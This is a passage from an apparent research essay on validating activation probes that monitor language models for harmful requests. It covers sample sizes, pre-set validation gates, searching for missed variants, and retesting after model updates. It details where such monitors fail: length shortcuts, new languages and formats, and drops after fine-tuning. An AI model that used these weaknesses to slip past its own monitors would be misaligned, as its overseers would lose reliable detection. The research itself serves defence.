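Suppose a developer tests n harmful requests in one variant and the probe catches them all. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. So 59 harmful requests without a miss are enough to say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. Gao uses the same calculation for false alarms:

n ≥ log(1 − confidence) / log(1 − highest acceptable rate)

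The number rises if the probe misses even one request:

| Miss rate to rule out | Requests needed with no misses | Requests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

These are minimums. A probe with a true miss rate of 3% has only a 17% chance of catching all 59 requests, so a good probe will often fail a test of this size. The same numbers apply to false alarms, so confirming a false positive rate below 1% takes at least 299 harmless texts.

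The examples must also be independent, because ten rewordings of one request provide much less evidence than ten different requests. In one test on web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates for choosing a threshold. This was too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below even 10%, so Gao set no threshold, although the probe's AUROC was 0.87.

Few small languages have enough labelled data. Testing ten languages in four formats, with 59 harmful requests for each of the 40 combinations, would take 2,360 requests. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* had 50 prompts per language in one set and 25 in the other. Even if a probe caught all 25 harmful requests in a test, that would only rule out miss rates above 11%. Aziz and colleagues had 572 harmful test prompts per language, but these were machine translations, which don't show how speakers would phrase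 a request.

Training a probe can take fewer examples than testing it. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) studies probes for spam and dishonesty when developers have too few positive examples to spare any for validation. Its experiments used a separate test set. A developer with 70 harmful Amharic requests would not have one, and might reasonably keep 59 of them for testing and use the other 11 to adjust the threshold.

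### Set pass conditions in advance

Li and colleagues propose a "validation contract" of eleven checks, called gates, most with a pass condition fixed before the final tests. Eight of them concern how well a probe predicts its target. The audit of their own probes passed five of the eight and gave the other three a partial result. Four of the eight are especially relevant to missed variants:

| Gate | Pass condition | Result |
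|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | AUROC falls by less than 15 points when the text is paraphrased | Pass: it fell by 0.7 points |
| Transfer | AUROC of at least 0.75 on kinds of harm withheld from training | Pass |
| Length | AUROC changes by at most 5 points when harmless texts are matched for length, or the analysis corrects for length | Partial |
| Natural distribution | AUROC of at least 0.70 on real conversations with chatbots | Partial: passed on the four of eight test sets that ran |

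The shortcut result covers only the 820 of 4,000 items that had a suitable paraphrase. The paraphrases also left item numbers in some prompts, and these correlated with the labels, so the probe could still have used them. The length check revealed a serious problem in an experiment that changed the persona in the conversation. On Llama-3.1-8B, response length alone gave an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.728 for the probe. The probe beat length only on Mistral, by 2.5 points.

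The other two gates have gaps that matter for finding variants. The transfer gate tests a probe on kinds of harm held out from training, so a probe could pass it and still fail in a new language or format. In the natural-distribution check, four test sets failed to load, including XSTest, a main source of hard negatives.

The pass conditions are also too lenient for a monitor. If scores in each class are normally distributed with equal variance, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 catches only about 9% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate. A probe whose AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.85 would pass the shortcut gate, but its recall at the same false positive rate would drop from 83% to 19%. Developers could keep fixed conditions but replace AUROC with a minimum recall at the deployed threshold in every withheld variant.

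Li and colleagues later removed the item numbers, kept repeated requests on the same side of each split, and trained new probes. On 800 prompts from an outside dataset, these probes had AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a classifier based on word frequencies. This is better evidence of transfer than the original shortcut result, though the prompts again came from a new source but not a new language.

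### Search the model for unlisted variants

All these tests depend on someone thinking of a variant. If a model detects variants separately and then merges them, developers could use the merged unit to find others:

1. Find a late unit that responds to harm in many variants.
2. List the earlier units that excite it, and look at the texts that activate each one.
3. Activate each earlier unit artificially, and measure how much the probe's score rises.
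4. For units that excite the merged unit but hardly raise the probe's score, write new examples of that variant and test the probe on them.

The third step should include effects that reach the probe through later units. In the toy model after the merge, the probe trained on variant A has zero weight on B's own unit, but activating that unit still raises the probe's score by 1 through the merged unit, compared with 2 for A's unit. A developer who looked only at the probe's weights would wrongly conclude that B has no effect on the score.

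Researchers have tried parts of this procedure. Lindsey and colleagues completed the first two steps for a general harm feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that features for particular dangers feed into it, but they weren't checking a monitoring probe. Two other studies each started with a probe and used sparse autoencoder features to look for its weaknesses.

Fomin measured how much weight a probe's features keep when a dataset is missing from the training data:

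retention of a feature = lowest value of (weight without a dataset / weight with all datasets)

If a feature's weight falls from 2 to 0.1 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 0.05, so its usefulness depends on that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama, 14 had a retention below 0.5. But removing those 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. This method finds cues that a probe shouldn't rely on, not variants it misses.

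Wiryadi looked for features that were more common in a probe's errors than in its correct answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, some were 10% to 15% more common in errors and loosely related to technical infrastructure and finance. On Gemma 3 12B, the method produced nothing useful. The method needs labelled errors, so developers can use it more easily to describe a known weakness than to discover a new one.

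Based on these studies, the full four-step procedure is therefore still a proposal. It would also miss any variant in which the model never computes the concept, since no unit would respond.

### Retest after every model update

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests whether unchanged probes keep working after Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B are updated. Duan trained linear probes for four concepts at six layers, applied up to twelve kinds of update to each model, and counted how often a probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05.

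| Update | Share of tests with a large drop | Share with AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Storing weights or activations less precisely (quantization) | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| Further training with LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| Further training with LoRA on a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of tests, compared with 36% for harmfulness probes and 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Recall was again more sensitive than AUROC. For harmfulness probes, the median loss was 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points in recall at a 1% false positive rate.

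Retraining the probes recovered about 98% of the lost performance in the median case, so the updated models usually still contained the information, but its direction had moved.

Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, learns a linear map from the new model's activations to the old model's, and applies the original probe to the mapped activations. In 216 tests, 111 probes needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. However, a repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70, which is a much weaker standard than restoring recall at a strict threshold.

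Duan doesn't report results by language. A map learned from English prompts might restore the probe in English but leave it misaligned in Swahili, so developers should learn the map from prompts in every variant and then repeat the tests for each one. Duan's results suggest doing this after any further training, while a quick check may be enough after quantization.
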